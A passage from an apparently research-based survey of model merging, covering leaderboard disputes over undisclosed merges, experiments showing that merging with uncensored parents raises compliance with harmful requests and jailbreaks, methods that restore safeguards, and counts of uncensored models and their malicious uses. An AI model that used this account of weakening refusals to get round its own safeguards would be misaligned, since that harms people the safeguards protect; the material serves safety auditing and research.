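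These results partly support the merge authors. Merging can produce real gains, and a merge of merges of merges may combine enough fine-tunes to benefit. But the largest average gain over the starting model, across all methods, models and merge sizes, was only 1.83 points. In a thread about hidden merges, Phil337 compared a fine-tune called Einstein v4, which scored 66.7, with merges that scored around 76 but performed about the same in his own testing. Hitit and colleagues' results don't suggest that merging alone could account for a nine-point gap.

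The study is only indirect evidence about the leaderboard cases. It did not test SLERP or DARE, the methods AutoMerger used, and it drew fine-tunes at random, whereas leaderboard authors chose strong parents and often trained the merge further. Some of the study's own gains may also come from training on the benchmarks, since the name of one Qwen fine-tune indicates that it was trained on MedMCQA, one of the sixteen tests. Training on a benchmark's published practice questions is legitimate, but it can raise scores more than it raises general ability.

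### Hidden by default

The maintainers first responded by marking merges with a "merge" tag. They turned down ajibawa-2023's request for a separate leaderboard because, they said, some merges were of high quality. A Hugging Face employee added the tag to many models himself, but tagging otherwise depended on what the maintainers called "user good faith".

The leaderboard's maintainers later hid merges from the default view, which annoyed model authors such as gate369, who had reached first place several times. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that the menu grouped merges with flagged and deleted models. Clémentine Fourrier, whom Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* introduces as the leaderboard's maintainer, answered that "it's almost impossible to get a clear view of the model lineage". The author of an ordinary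 fine-tune at least knows the starting model and the new data. Merges had become "merges of merges of merges of deleted models", so their authors could contaminate them by accident, and after a few rounds of merging the scores often did not carry over to actual use. In adamo1139's thread, the maintainers added that people had flooded the ranking with merges, and that most visitors wanted a model to use or fine-tune, so an untraceable history of data and licences was a drawback.

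The leaderboard could hide merges only if it could recognise them, so Fourrier and adamo1139 began flagging untagged merges. Their rules also covered fine-tunes of other people's merges. Flags were originally warnings about unfair results, and Hugging Face's *FAQ* gives as examples models trained on the test data and unattributed copies of other models. Now a flag could also mean missing metadata. In *False Flagging*, Walmart-the-bag protested that his merge was older than the tag. His model card named both parents and the method, but the maintainers kept the flag until he updated the metadata. They also flagged models that were not merges, reportedly including Mistral AI's own Mixtral Instruct, and at the time they had no function for removing a mistaken flag. Because models were flagged for missing metadata and by mistake, the number of flags does not show how much cheating took place.

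Much of this work was manual. The leaderboard's code contained a list of flagged models, each with a link to the discussion about it, and Habib recorded one addition in *flag model*. The maintainers also required submissions to have a licence tag and a model card of a minimum length, but these filters could not verify that the information was true. Fourrier told rishiraj that there were "no good ways at the moment" to make authors declare their parent models or training data, and asked for suggestions. A compulsory parent field would have helped with careless authors, but one participant pointed out that dishonest authors could still lie in it.

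In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the leaderboard's benchmarks. The second version also rescaled each score so that random guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100. Users could vote on which models to test first, and a "maintainer's choice" filter showed only models from selected developers. According to the announcement, some top models of the first version had gone through more than 20 steps of merging or fine-tuning. None of these appeared in the new top ten, but Hugging Face had started by testing its selected models, so their absence is weak evidence of how they would have scored.

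New questions removed the advantage of memorising the old ones but didn't help identify a merge's parents. Merges were soon mislabelled again. fblgit complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that authors were submitting models as non-merges despite describing them as merged. He asked the maintainers to either enforce the category or drop it. They offered to flag specific examples he reported, as they had done under the leaderboard's first version.

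### The closure and what came after

The leaderboard closed in March 2025. On 14 March burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, wrote that it was "completed, retired, dead", and recommended several other leaderboards, including Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. He gave no explicit reason for the closure, but remarked that sharing the work among many groups is more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every model. He did not mention merges or contamination, so they cannot be named as the cause. Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists the leaderboard among its archived projects and says it evaluated over 11,000 models.

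Nearly a year later, the company introduced a decentralised system for reporting benchmark scores. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) explains that a benchmark's page on the Hub now collects scores from model repositories and ranks them. Any user can propose a score for any model, though the model's author can hide it. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the system keeps a version history of submissions. Hugging Face concedes that the system will not "stop training on test sets", but expects it to show who evaluated what, when and how.

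The new rankings contain less information about merges than the old one. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists the fields of an entry, which include the model's name, its score, the source of the score and whether anyone has independently verified it. No field marks a model as a merge or names its parents, so users have to look for the parents on the model's own page.

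## Experiments on what merging does to a model's safeguards

The Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks measured ability, so a merge that complied with every harmful request could still have ranked first. In 2024, researchers began testing how merging affects safeguards. Merging weakened the safeguards in some experiments and restored them in others. In most of the experiments, researchers sent a model a fixed list of harmful requests and had a second model, the judge, classify each answer as safe or harmful.

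### Merging with a less safe parent

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, ran what they believed was the first study of how merging affects safeguards. They merged general-purpose Instruct models, which had strong safeguards, with specialist fine-tunes, which had weaker ones. They paired Llama 3 8B Instruct with the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-8B, and Mistral 7B Instruct with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics model.

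The table shows the results for TIES. "Safe" is the percentage of 1,733 harmful requests that received a safe answer, and "accuracy" is the percentage of correct answers in the specialist's field. The researchers chose the merge's settings in three ways: a manual search, an automatic search that rewarded specialist answers, and an automatic search that also rewarded refusals.

| Model | Llama pair: safe | Accuracy | Mistral pair: safe | Accuracy |
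|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct parent | 97.9 | 68.9 | 91.5 | 49.6 |
| Specialist parent | 48.3 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 53.1 |
| Merge, manual search | 89.3 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 53.7 |
| Merge, specialist answers only | 79.8 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 52.0 |
| Merge, specialist answers and refusals | 96.0 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 54.2 |

With manual settings, both merges were less safe than the Instruct parent but safer than the specialist, so the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong for most of these merges. The search that rewarded only specialist answers gave the worst results, making the Mistral merge less safe than either parent. Some of that damage came from the quality of the questions used in the search. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced generated biomedical questions with real ones, the Llama merge rose from 79.8 to 89.7 per cent safe without any safety data.

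Their remedy treats refusal as one more skill to preserve. An uncensored model, meaning one whose safeguards someone removed or weakened on purpose, writes harmful questions. The parents answer them, and the judge picks out the refusals to serve as model answers. The search then minimises

L = L(safety) + α · L(specialist)

where each L measures how far the merge's answers are from the model answers, and α was 0.3. The search changes only the parents' shares and the merging method's settings, so nobody trains the weights further. In the Llama pair this cost half a point of accuracy compared with the manual search. The remedy needs at least one parent with good safeguards, and its results may look slightly too good because the same judge, Llama Guard 2, selected the refusals and graded the merges.

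### How the parent's weight changes the result

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) systematically varied a parent's weight in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They added the task vector of either an uncensored version or a harmless mathematics fine-tune to each of three Instruct models, using four methods and five weights, for a total of 120 merges. The table shows the percentage of 400 harmful requests that each model complied with under task arithmetic. λ scales the added task vector, so λ = 0 is the original Instruct model.

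| Model and added parent | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 7B, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
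| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The merged models complied with steadily more harmful requests as the uncensored parent's share of the merge increased. A scoring error on requests for copyrighted text largely explains why merging with the mathematics parent appeared to make Qwen and Llama safer. Mistral's safeguards were already weak, and merging with the mathematics parent damaged them about as much as merging with the uncensored one did.

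Ma, Shi and colleagues conclude that the results depend on the task vector rather than the method, because the four methods scored within 3.5 points of one another. But each merge added only one task vector to an Instruct model, so there were no disagreements between parents for TIES to resolve.

The choice of merging method seems to matter more when several fine-tunes are involved. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) merged Llama 3 8B Instruct with a programming fine-tune. The parents complied with 21.5 and 61.3 per cent of harmful requests. The Model Stock merge complied with 17.3 per cent and the TIES merge with 45.0 per cent, though the two methods also used different settings.

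Merging two models in equal parts does not guarantee that they influence the result equally, either. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, for safety in two ways. One version learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other learned to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-step scale. The researchers then merged the two versions in equal parts, using four methods. The merges still refused 81 to 85 per cent of harmful requests, close to the refusing parent's 88 per cent, but grading accuracy fell from the grading parent's 77 per cent to at most 12.9 per cent. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so the merges had probably stopped giving grades in most cases.

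The two fine-tunes' task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they had not pulled the weights in opposite directions. But the refusal task vector was four to five times longer in every layer, and TIES kept its sign at 73.5 per cent of the positions where the signs conflicted. The difference in length is only part of the explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on as little data as the grading parent, its weights changed less, but three of the four merges still scored no higher than 10.5 per cent on grading. The fourth, DARE with TIES, reached 20 per cent but refused only 29.2 per cent of harmful requests.

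### Merging to protect safeguards

Fine-tuning often weakens safeguards even when the new data are harmless. Three groups have used merging to repair this damage.

MergeAlign, from Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, adds two complete task vectors to a base model:

θₘ = θ₀ + τ(domain) + τ(alignment)

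The domain vector comes from a specialist, and the alignment vector comes from the Instruct version of the same base model. For Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance, the merge matched the Instruct model's safety and lost little of the specialist's skill. The medical merge answered 99.67 per cent of harmful requests safely and scored 61.33 on medical benchmarks. Training all of the specialist's weights on safety preferences instead of merging gave 89.55 per cent and 58.58.

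SLERP scored about 10 per cent lower on safety than MergeAlign. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that the parents' weights interfered with one another. A simpler explanation may be that a halfway SLERP merge keeps only about half of each task vector, while MergeAlign keeps all of both.

MergeAlign also made a Qwen 2.5 programming specialist safer, with little loss of programming skill. But the merge with a Qwen 2.5 mathematics specialist lost both safety and mathematical ability. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights.

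Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, merged a fine-tune with its own earlier self, the Instruct model from which it started:

θₘ = (1 − λ) · θ(Instruct) + λ · θ(fine-tune)

This is the same as adding a fraction λ of the fine-tuning changes to the Instruct model. They chose λ by performance on the new task, without safety data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.2% of these requests and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to 9.1%.

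| Fine-tuning task | Llama: fine-tune | Llama: merge | Qwen: fine-tune | Qwen: merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 4.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Programming | 11.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Using software tools | 3.5 | 2.4 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Across all three models, including Gemma 2 2B, the merge gave fewer harmful answers than the fine-tune in ten of twelve cases. It also scored higher on the new task in nine of the twelve, and in the other three it lost at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Merging could repair only damage that fine-tuning had done, so it changed little where Qwen's safeguards had survived. For the Llama medical model, 4.1 per cent of answers were harmful after linear averaging and 24.3 per cent after SLERP. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method, so the gap may come from different mixing shares as much as from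 different formulas.

SafeMERGE changes only selected layers. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, which they revised in April 2026, worked with LoRA fine-tuning, in which training adjusts a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest alone. They first trained a separate "safe" model on up to 2,500 examples of safe answers to harmful requests. Their method then treats each layer as follows:

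- Subtract the unaligned model's weights, usually those of the pretrained base, from the Instruct model's. The result, V, represents what safety training changed in that layer.
- Project the fine-tune's change to the layer, F, onto V, using the matrix C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.
- Compute the cosine similarity between F and CF. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
- If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace F with αF + (1 − α)S, where S is the safe model's change to the same layer. Otherwise leave F as it is.

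Djuhera and colleagues also tested Farn and colleagues' method, which merges every layer. The table shows results for both methods on models fine-tuned on school mathematics. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful answers on the DirectHarm test, and "maths" is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Maths | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmful | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 11.3 | 73.8 | 14.2 | 54.6 |
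| Fine-tune | 28.3 | 78.2 | 22.1 | 77.0 |
| Fine-tune merged with Instruct in every layer | 13.5 | 77.1 | 17.7 | 65.7 |
| SafeMERGE | 8.8 | 78.5 | 10.1 | 78.4 |

Merging every layer lowered the Qwen model's mathematics score by more than 11 points, a much larger loss than Farn and colleagues found on their own tasks. SafeMERGE caused no loss here, but it depends on finding the right layers. When Djuhera and colleagues instead picked the layers by distance, ignoring direction, the Llama model's mathematics score fell to 42.1.

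SafeMERGE produced models safer than the original Instruct models, which it can do because the safe model adds new refusal training. The main results include no test of whether these models also refuse harmless requests more often, so some of the gain may be excessive caution. General knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed, which rules out a broader loss of ability.

### Why merging can do both

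Harmful and protective merges often use the same arithmetic. Farn and colleagues and Ma, Shi and colleagues both started from an Instruct model and added a fraction, λ, of a task vector. Farn and colleagues took the vector from ordinary fine-tuning that had weakened the safeguards by accident, while Ma, Shi and colleagues took it from a model whose safeguards someone had removed on purpose. A small λ keeps the merge close to the Instruct model. For Qwen, compliance is 19.5 per cent in the Instruct model (λ = 0), 26.8 per cent at λ = 0.2 and 60.3 per cent in the uncensored model (λ = 1), so whether the merge at 0.2 counts as harmful or protective depends on which of the two models it is compared with.

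Merging an Instruct model with its pretrained base shrinks the alignment vector. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such merges for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As the base model's share of the merge grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level. MergeAlign instead adds the whole alignment vector to a specialist model.

The proportions can also vary by layer. A specialist's useful changes and its damage to the safeguards can lie partly in different layers, in which case SafeMERGE can dilute the damage and keep the useful changes, while an average over the whole model dilutes both. Whether a merge is safe therefore depends on which parents go in, how large their changes are, and how much weight each gets in each layer.

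### Whether testing the parents is enough

Hammoud and colleagues recommend checking the safeguards of every parent before merging. This is sensible because a parent that complies with most harmful requests is an obvious risk. Checking the parents would be enough if a merge were never less safe than its least safe parent. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* makes a narrower claim about merges of a pretrained base and Instruct model. It calls the base a "Safety Floor" because the merge cannot be less safe than the base.

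A merged model can be less safe than all of its parents. In tests by Ma, Liu and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct complied with 54.8 per cent of harmful requests and a mathematics fine-tune complied with 46.0 per cent. Three ordinary merges of the two complied with 55.8, 62.0 and 63.8 per cent, so all were less safe than both parents, although the first was only one percentage point worse than Mistral 7B Instruct. Hammoud and colleagues found a larger gap when they merged three models that gave safe answers to 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0 per cent of requests. Of the three merges tuned only for specialist answers, two gave safe answers to 48 to 49 per cent of requests and the third to 62 per cent, all below the least safe parent.

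The parents in these examples already had visible weaknesses. However, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that parents that pass safety tests individually can still produce an unsafe merge. The finished merge therefore needs its own test.

### What a safety audit would measure

A behavioural audit of a merge needs at least four kinds of measurement:

- **Refusal of harmful requests.** The auditor sends a standard set, such as the 400 requests that Ma, Shi and colleagues used, and reports results by type of harm as well as in total. Farn and colleagues found that merging reduced harmful answers in most categories but left some unchanged.
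- **Refusal of harmless requests.** A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful set. Gemma 3 1B refused 7 per cent of harmless requests in the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, while the merges refused 19 to 27 per cent.
- **Loss of ability.** A model that produces nonsense also gives few harmful answers. The auditor should test general ability and whatever skill the merge's author advertises.
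- **Comparison with every parent.** The parents and, where possible, the base model should get the same requests, system prompt, decoding settings and judge. The auditor can then tell an inherited weakness from one that merging introduced.

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the first three in a single test suite. It has three sets of requests that a model should refuse and a fourth set, XSTest, that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. It also tests mathematics, programming, following instructions and understanding several languages.

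*LED-Merging* shows why an audit should test ability as well as safety. Its method finds the weights most important for safety and for each skill, and keeps the parents' changes to them from overlapping. This cut the Mistral merge's compliance to 16 per cent. However, the merge solved 50.3 per cent of school mathematics problems, compared with 50.2 per cent for Mistral Instruct, so on that test it gained practically nothing from its mathematics parent, which solved 75.4 per cent. The equivalent Llama merge solved 49.9 per cent, although both of its parents solved about 80 per cent.

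A merge's safety score means little without its parents' scores on the same test, because tests differ so much in difficulty. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to none of the AdvBench requests used by Farn and colleagues, to about 2 per cent of those used by Hammoud and colleagues and to 21.5 per cent of those used by Ma, Liu and colleagues. A rule that a merge must give harmful answers to less than 5 per cent of requests would pass or fail the same model depending on the list used. If a parent is no longer on the hub, as happened with Marcoroni-7B-v3, the auditor can still compare the merge with its base and the remaining parents, but cannot say for certain what merging changed.

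Sample size matters too. If a model complies with a share p of n requests, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that complies with 20 per cent of test requests, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 50 requests and 4 points with 400. At the same confidence level, a merge that refuses all 400 could still comply with up to about 0.75 per cent of similar requests (3/400).

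Song and Zheng add that an average can hide differences between levels of ability, because a merge may refuse reliably in simple tasks but less reliably in the demanding tasks people chose it for.

### What such tests miss

Plain requests do not show how a merge responds to someone trying to get past its refusals. Ma, Shi and colleagues also tested merges with attacks, including well-known jailbreak prompts, which are worded to defeat refusals, using 50 requests per model. The Llama 3.1 8B merges and the Qwen 2.5 7B merges with the mathematics parent had looked safe on plain requests. With jailbreak prompts, the Llama merges complied with 22 to 24 per cent of requests and the Qwen merges with 66 to 76 per cent.

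Merging may not have caused this weakness. Gemma 2 9B complied with 2 per cent of plain requests both before and after merging, while its compliance with jailbreak prompts went from 64 to 60 per cent. A repair can also leave the weakness in place. When the researchers applied a version of SafeMERGE to a Qwen merge with an uncensored parent, compliance with plain requests fell from 46 per cent to the original Qwen model's level, but compliance with jailbreak prompts stayed at about three quarters, the same as the original's. Neither Farn and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues tested jailbreaks, so their results apply only to plain requests.

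Judges also make mistakes. Ma, Shi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed, and this rule matched human labels for 84 of 100 answers. Used alone, one of those judges, Llama Guard 3, matched the human labels much less often and gave compliance rates 10 to 40 points higher than the joint rule. The MergeAlign and SafeMERGE results rely heavily on Llama Guard 3, although Djuhera and colleagues found similar trends with another judge. A constant bias distorts a comparison between a merge and its parents less than it distorts an absolute score.

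Refusal tests also do not measure a model's knowledge. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed while the toxicity results worsened. The models already contained this knowledge, and merging changed only how readily they used some of their abilities.

### How closely laboratory merges resemble those on hubs

The experiments resemble ordinary merging on a hub. They use the same standard methods and popular model families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, mostly in sizes from 1 to 14 billion weights. Both Hammoud and colleagues and Ma, Liu and colleagues also used fine-tunes published by other people, so their merges are probably the closest to what a hobbyist would make.

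Another team, He and colleagues, trained 40 specialist models themselves instead of using hub models, because published models varied too much in quality and documentation, many had several skills at once, and some merged poorly despite sharing a base. Using controlled parents makes it easier to find out what caused a change, but it leaves out the uneven, poorly documented models that an auditor is most likely to meet. Hub authors may also not know whether a parent's label is accurate. Ma, Shi and colleagues found that one published model, advertised as having its refusals removed, complied with 21 per cent of harmful requests, about the same as the original Qwen model.

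These studies differ most from merging on public hubs in the number of generations. Nearly all of them merge once and test the result, whereas some top models on the leaderboard had gone through more than 20 steps of merging or fine-tuning. Repeated merging with clean models should dilute the changes inherited from an uncensored ancestor, just as it dilutes the effects of training on leaked test questions, unless both parents inherited the same changes. After two equal-weight merges with clean models, a quarter of the ancestor's task vector remains. If the Qwen results carry over to such a chain, the final model would comply with roughly 27 to 33 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 19.5 per cent for the Instruct model.

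## Surveys of models published with their safeguards removed

Merge authors can choose from thousands of uncensored parent models, and may also use one with weakened safeguards by accident. Three surveys of uncensored models on Hugging Face report headline totals of 8,608, 11,598 and 3,471, but much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, collected language models whose names, tags or model cards contained keywords such as "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, gathered 17,104 candidate models and classified each by its description and its links to other models and datasets. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) combined keyword searches with a crawl of 15 prolific accounts, then used GPT-5 to sort the results.

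| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | 9 September 2025 | 1 July 2025 | Early March 2026 |
| All repositories | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | At least 4,609 | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Merges | Not reported | 744 | 547 |

The 3,471 figure counts only what 10a Labs calls originals, models whose safeguards the uploader removed on purpose. Adding merges and compressed copies, most of them quantized, gives 12,182 models. The other 178 repositories are datasets. The model count is close to Lin and colleagues' 11,598, but their definition of an uncensored model includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model in their survey is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model with nearly 20 million downloads.

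Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which many uploaders use for models whose safeguards they have not removed, and nobody checked the results individually. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to check its 17,727 candidates and rejected 30 per cent as false matches. If the same share of Sokhansanj's repositories were false matches, about 6,000 would remain.

The surveys also cover different periods. 10a Labs left out models published before 2024, but its data extend six months past Sokhansanj's. In November 2025, a new program made removing safeguards much easier, and uploaders went from producing about 89 originals a month to about 338. About 1,500 of the 3,471 originals therefore appeared after both other surveys had ended.

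Journalists have published newer but narrower counts. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), by NPR's Huo Jingnan, reports over 6,000 models with safeguards removed by one method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 under three tags in July. Both counts are lower than 10a Labs' total for March, probably because they rely on a few labels.

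Merges make up a small share of the repositories in these surveys: 547 of 12,360, or 4.4 per cent, in 10a Labs' data and 6.4 per cent in Lin and colleagues' data. Without compressed copies and datasets, the shares rise to 14 per cent and about a quarter, respectively. The merge counts exclude compressed copies of merges, but even 10a Labs' whole collection was less than half a per cent of the Hub's repositories at the time.

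Lin and colleagues found the Hub's "Not-For-All-Audiences" warning label on only 1,916 of their 11,598 models, or 16.5 per cent. They treat the label as a sign that Hugging Face had found the model in breach of its content policy, although uploaders can also add it themselves. The other 83.5 per cent include base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, so the low share doesn't mean that moderators overlooked them all.

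### How readily the models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgement of whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7 per cent of 300 samples. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. 10a Labs quotes 74.1 per cent for the modified models, a figure from the study's earlier preprint.

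The gap is too large to be due to sampling chance, but 80 per cent is not an estimate for the whole Hub. The selection favoured large, recent models. Judging by their names, the smallest had 14 billion weights, whereas the most common size in the survey was about 8 billion. Nearly half of the requests concerned Chinese regulations, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence. A model can comply with many such requests without giving dangerous help.

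The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge, and it refused less often than its one tested parent. Sokhansanj suggests that merging can make uncensored models less safe, but the merge may have inherited its behaviour from an untested parent. Lin and colleagues tested twelve merges and their parents. The merges answered 65.8 per cent of harmful requests without a recognisable refusal, and the parents answered 62.5 per cent, so most of the compliance was already present in the parents.

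### Merges that the surveys miss

A keyword search finds models whose uploaders say they removed the safeguards, but Sokhansanj acknowledges that it may miss models described in different terms. Lin and colleagues tried to find such models by tracing relations, such as the link between a model and its training data. One model's description didn't mention safeguards, but its metadata listed a training dataset known for harmful content. In their test, the model answered 92.7 per cent of harmful requests.

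One classifier identifies uncensored models by combining each model's description with those of its neighbours in a graph of models and datasets linked by fine-tuning, merging, compression and copying. It correctly classified 98.9 per cent of 2,436 labelled models, compared with 74.2 per cent for keyword matching and 85.4 per cent for a language model given the metadata.

Those scores probably overstate how well the classifier would find a merge whose uploader did not disclose that its safeguards had been removed. The uncensored examples came from a directory of uncensored models and from models tagged "uncensored", while the safe examples came from official organisations that described their safety training. The classifier had to guess the status of models whose uploaders said nothing either way. Searches for uncensored-model keywords also supplied 15,732 of the 17,104 candidates, so models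 without those keywords could be missed before classification.

10a Labs' method has the same limitation, since GPT-5 received only what the searches and crawls returned. Nobody compared its decisions with human labels, so the share of models it misclassified is unknown. The table shows how each method would handle four hypothetical merges, all with weakened safeguards.

| Merge | Keyword search | Classifier reading the card | Tracing relations |
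|---|---|---|---|
| Has "uncensored" in its name | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Has a neutral name but lists a parent called "uncensored" | Finds it if the search covers the card | Finds it if the search returned it | Finds it if it is in the pool |
| Lists a neutrally named parent trained on harmful data | Misses it | Probably misses it | Can find it if it is in the pool |
| Has a neutral name and lists no parents | Misses it | Misses it | Almost certainly misses it |

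Some merge authors cannot label a parent's weakened safeguards because they don't know that fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, reports different harmfulness scores for models trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. A complete description of the training would therefore not reveal how safe the parent is. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* showed that merging an Instruct model with its own base can also weaken safeguards, and neither parent's name would contain a warning.

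Researchers could find these merges by running models from the Hub, but there are too many to test them all. Lin and colleagues estimated that installing one model takes at least ten minutes and that the Hub held 700,000 language models in June 2024. At that rate, installation alone would take one machine over 13 years. Smaller tests need a sample, and well-documented models are easier to include. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) covers fourteen models from two small families. They were chosen to include some whose cards lack safety notes, but the sample still leans towards publicly documented fine-tunes. The 547 merges in 10a Labs' survey are therefore best read as a count of the merges that were documented openly enough to find.

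### Why removing a repository does not remove the model

10a Labs divides the accounts into producers, who remove safeguards, and redistributors, who repackage the results for ordinary hardware. It found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed models. Most producers (61 per cent) published just one model. Redistribution was far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the compressed copies.

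The largest redistributor, mradermacher, made 2,905 copies. It takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussion threads, so a model can be copied at a stranger's request without any contact between its producer and the redistributor. Another of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Its 364 uncensored copies are about 1.4 per cent of that total, although 10a Labs' own table gives 6 per cent. An account like this can spread uncensored models without seeking them out.

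If the original repository of a popular model were deleted, copies would remain on the Hub. The 3,471 originals had 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 each, but the copies were spread unevenly. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each on average, while the other originals averaged fewer than two. An obscure model without copies could disappear from the Hub if its repository were deleted.

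Hugging Face would have a wider effect if it removed a redistributor. The second-largest account, with 936 copies, disappeared from the Hub after 10a Labs collected its data. This removed 11 per cent of the compressed copies in the survey, at least until someone replaced them. 10a Labs says the models persist as downstream copies, but doesn't say how many of the 936 were available elsewhere.

Quantized copies accounted for 47.5 per cent of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data but only 10.1 per cent of downloads. The download share is probably too low, because Sokhansanj counted models without an explicit precision label as full-precision. The account mradermacher alone had 21.5 per cent of downloads. All seven of its models in Sokhansanj's test were in GGUF, a file format made for running models on ordinary hardware, and none had a precision level in its name. Downloads were also highly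 concentrated. According to the paper's abstract, the top 5 per cent of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, had over 60 per cent of downloads, but the results section attributes that share to just five accounts.

Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the same account and model names and found 3,826 of the models they studied, or 33 per cent. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope 1,670, with some models on both. A search by name misses renamed copies, so the true share may be higher.

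Some users are preparing for hubs to remove models. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on the forum PyTorchKR, describes a members-only archive in which people share model files directly from their own computers. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one person holds. The archive's public catalogue had 33 entries on 30 November 2026, including 23 models with their refusals removed. All of the source repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day, so there is no evidence yet that the archive can keep a deleted model available. Copying a merged model preserves its weights but may not preserve the record of its parents.

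### What people build with them

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began before the surge in uncensored models and coincided with the spread of Ollama, a service that makes models easy to download and run locally.

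The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous. They had no category for harmless applications, so a program that summarises documents with an uncensored model would count as ambiguous.

Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals reviewed 1,045 GitHub repositories and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of them benign and 14, or 6 per cent, malicious. All 14 offered sexual or otherwise explicit role-play or storytelling. The two teams searched at different times and in different ways, so the gap could reflect a real change, but it could equally come from how they distinguished malicious applications from benign ones.

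On the web, the proportions were reversed. Lin and colleagues started with 853 services advertised as uncensored and confirmed that 52 used uncensored open-weight models. They classed 43 of the 52 as offering malicious services, mainly explicit role-play (37) and hacking or malicious code (10), with some offering both. Because the sample included only services that advertised a lack of restrictions, it is a poor guide to how others use these models. One role-play service had renamed its two uncensored models, which hid their origin from customers, as an unlabelled merge hides its parents.

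### Legitimate uses and misuse

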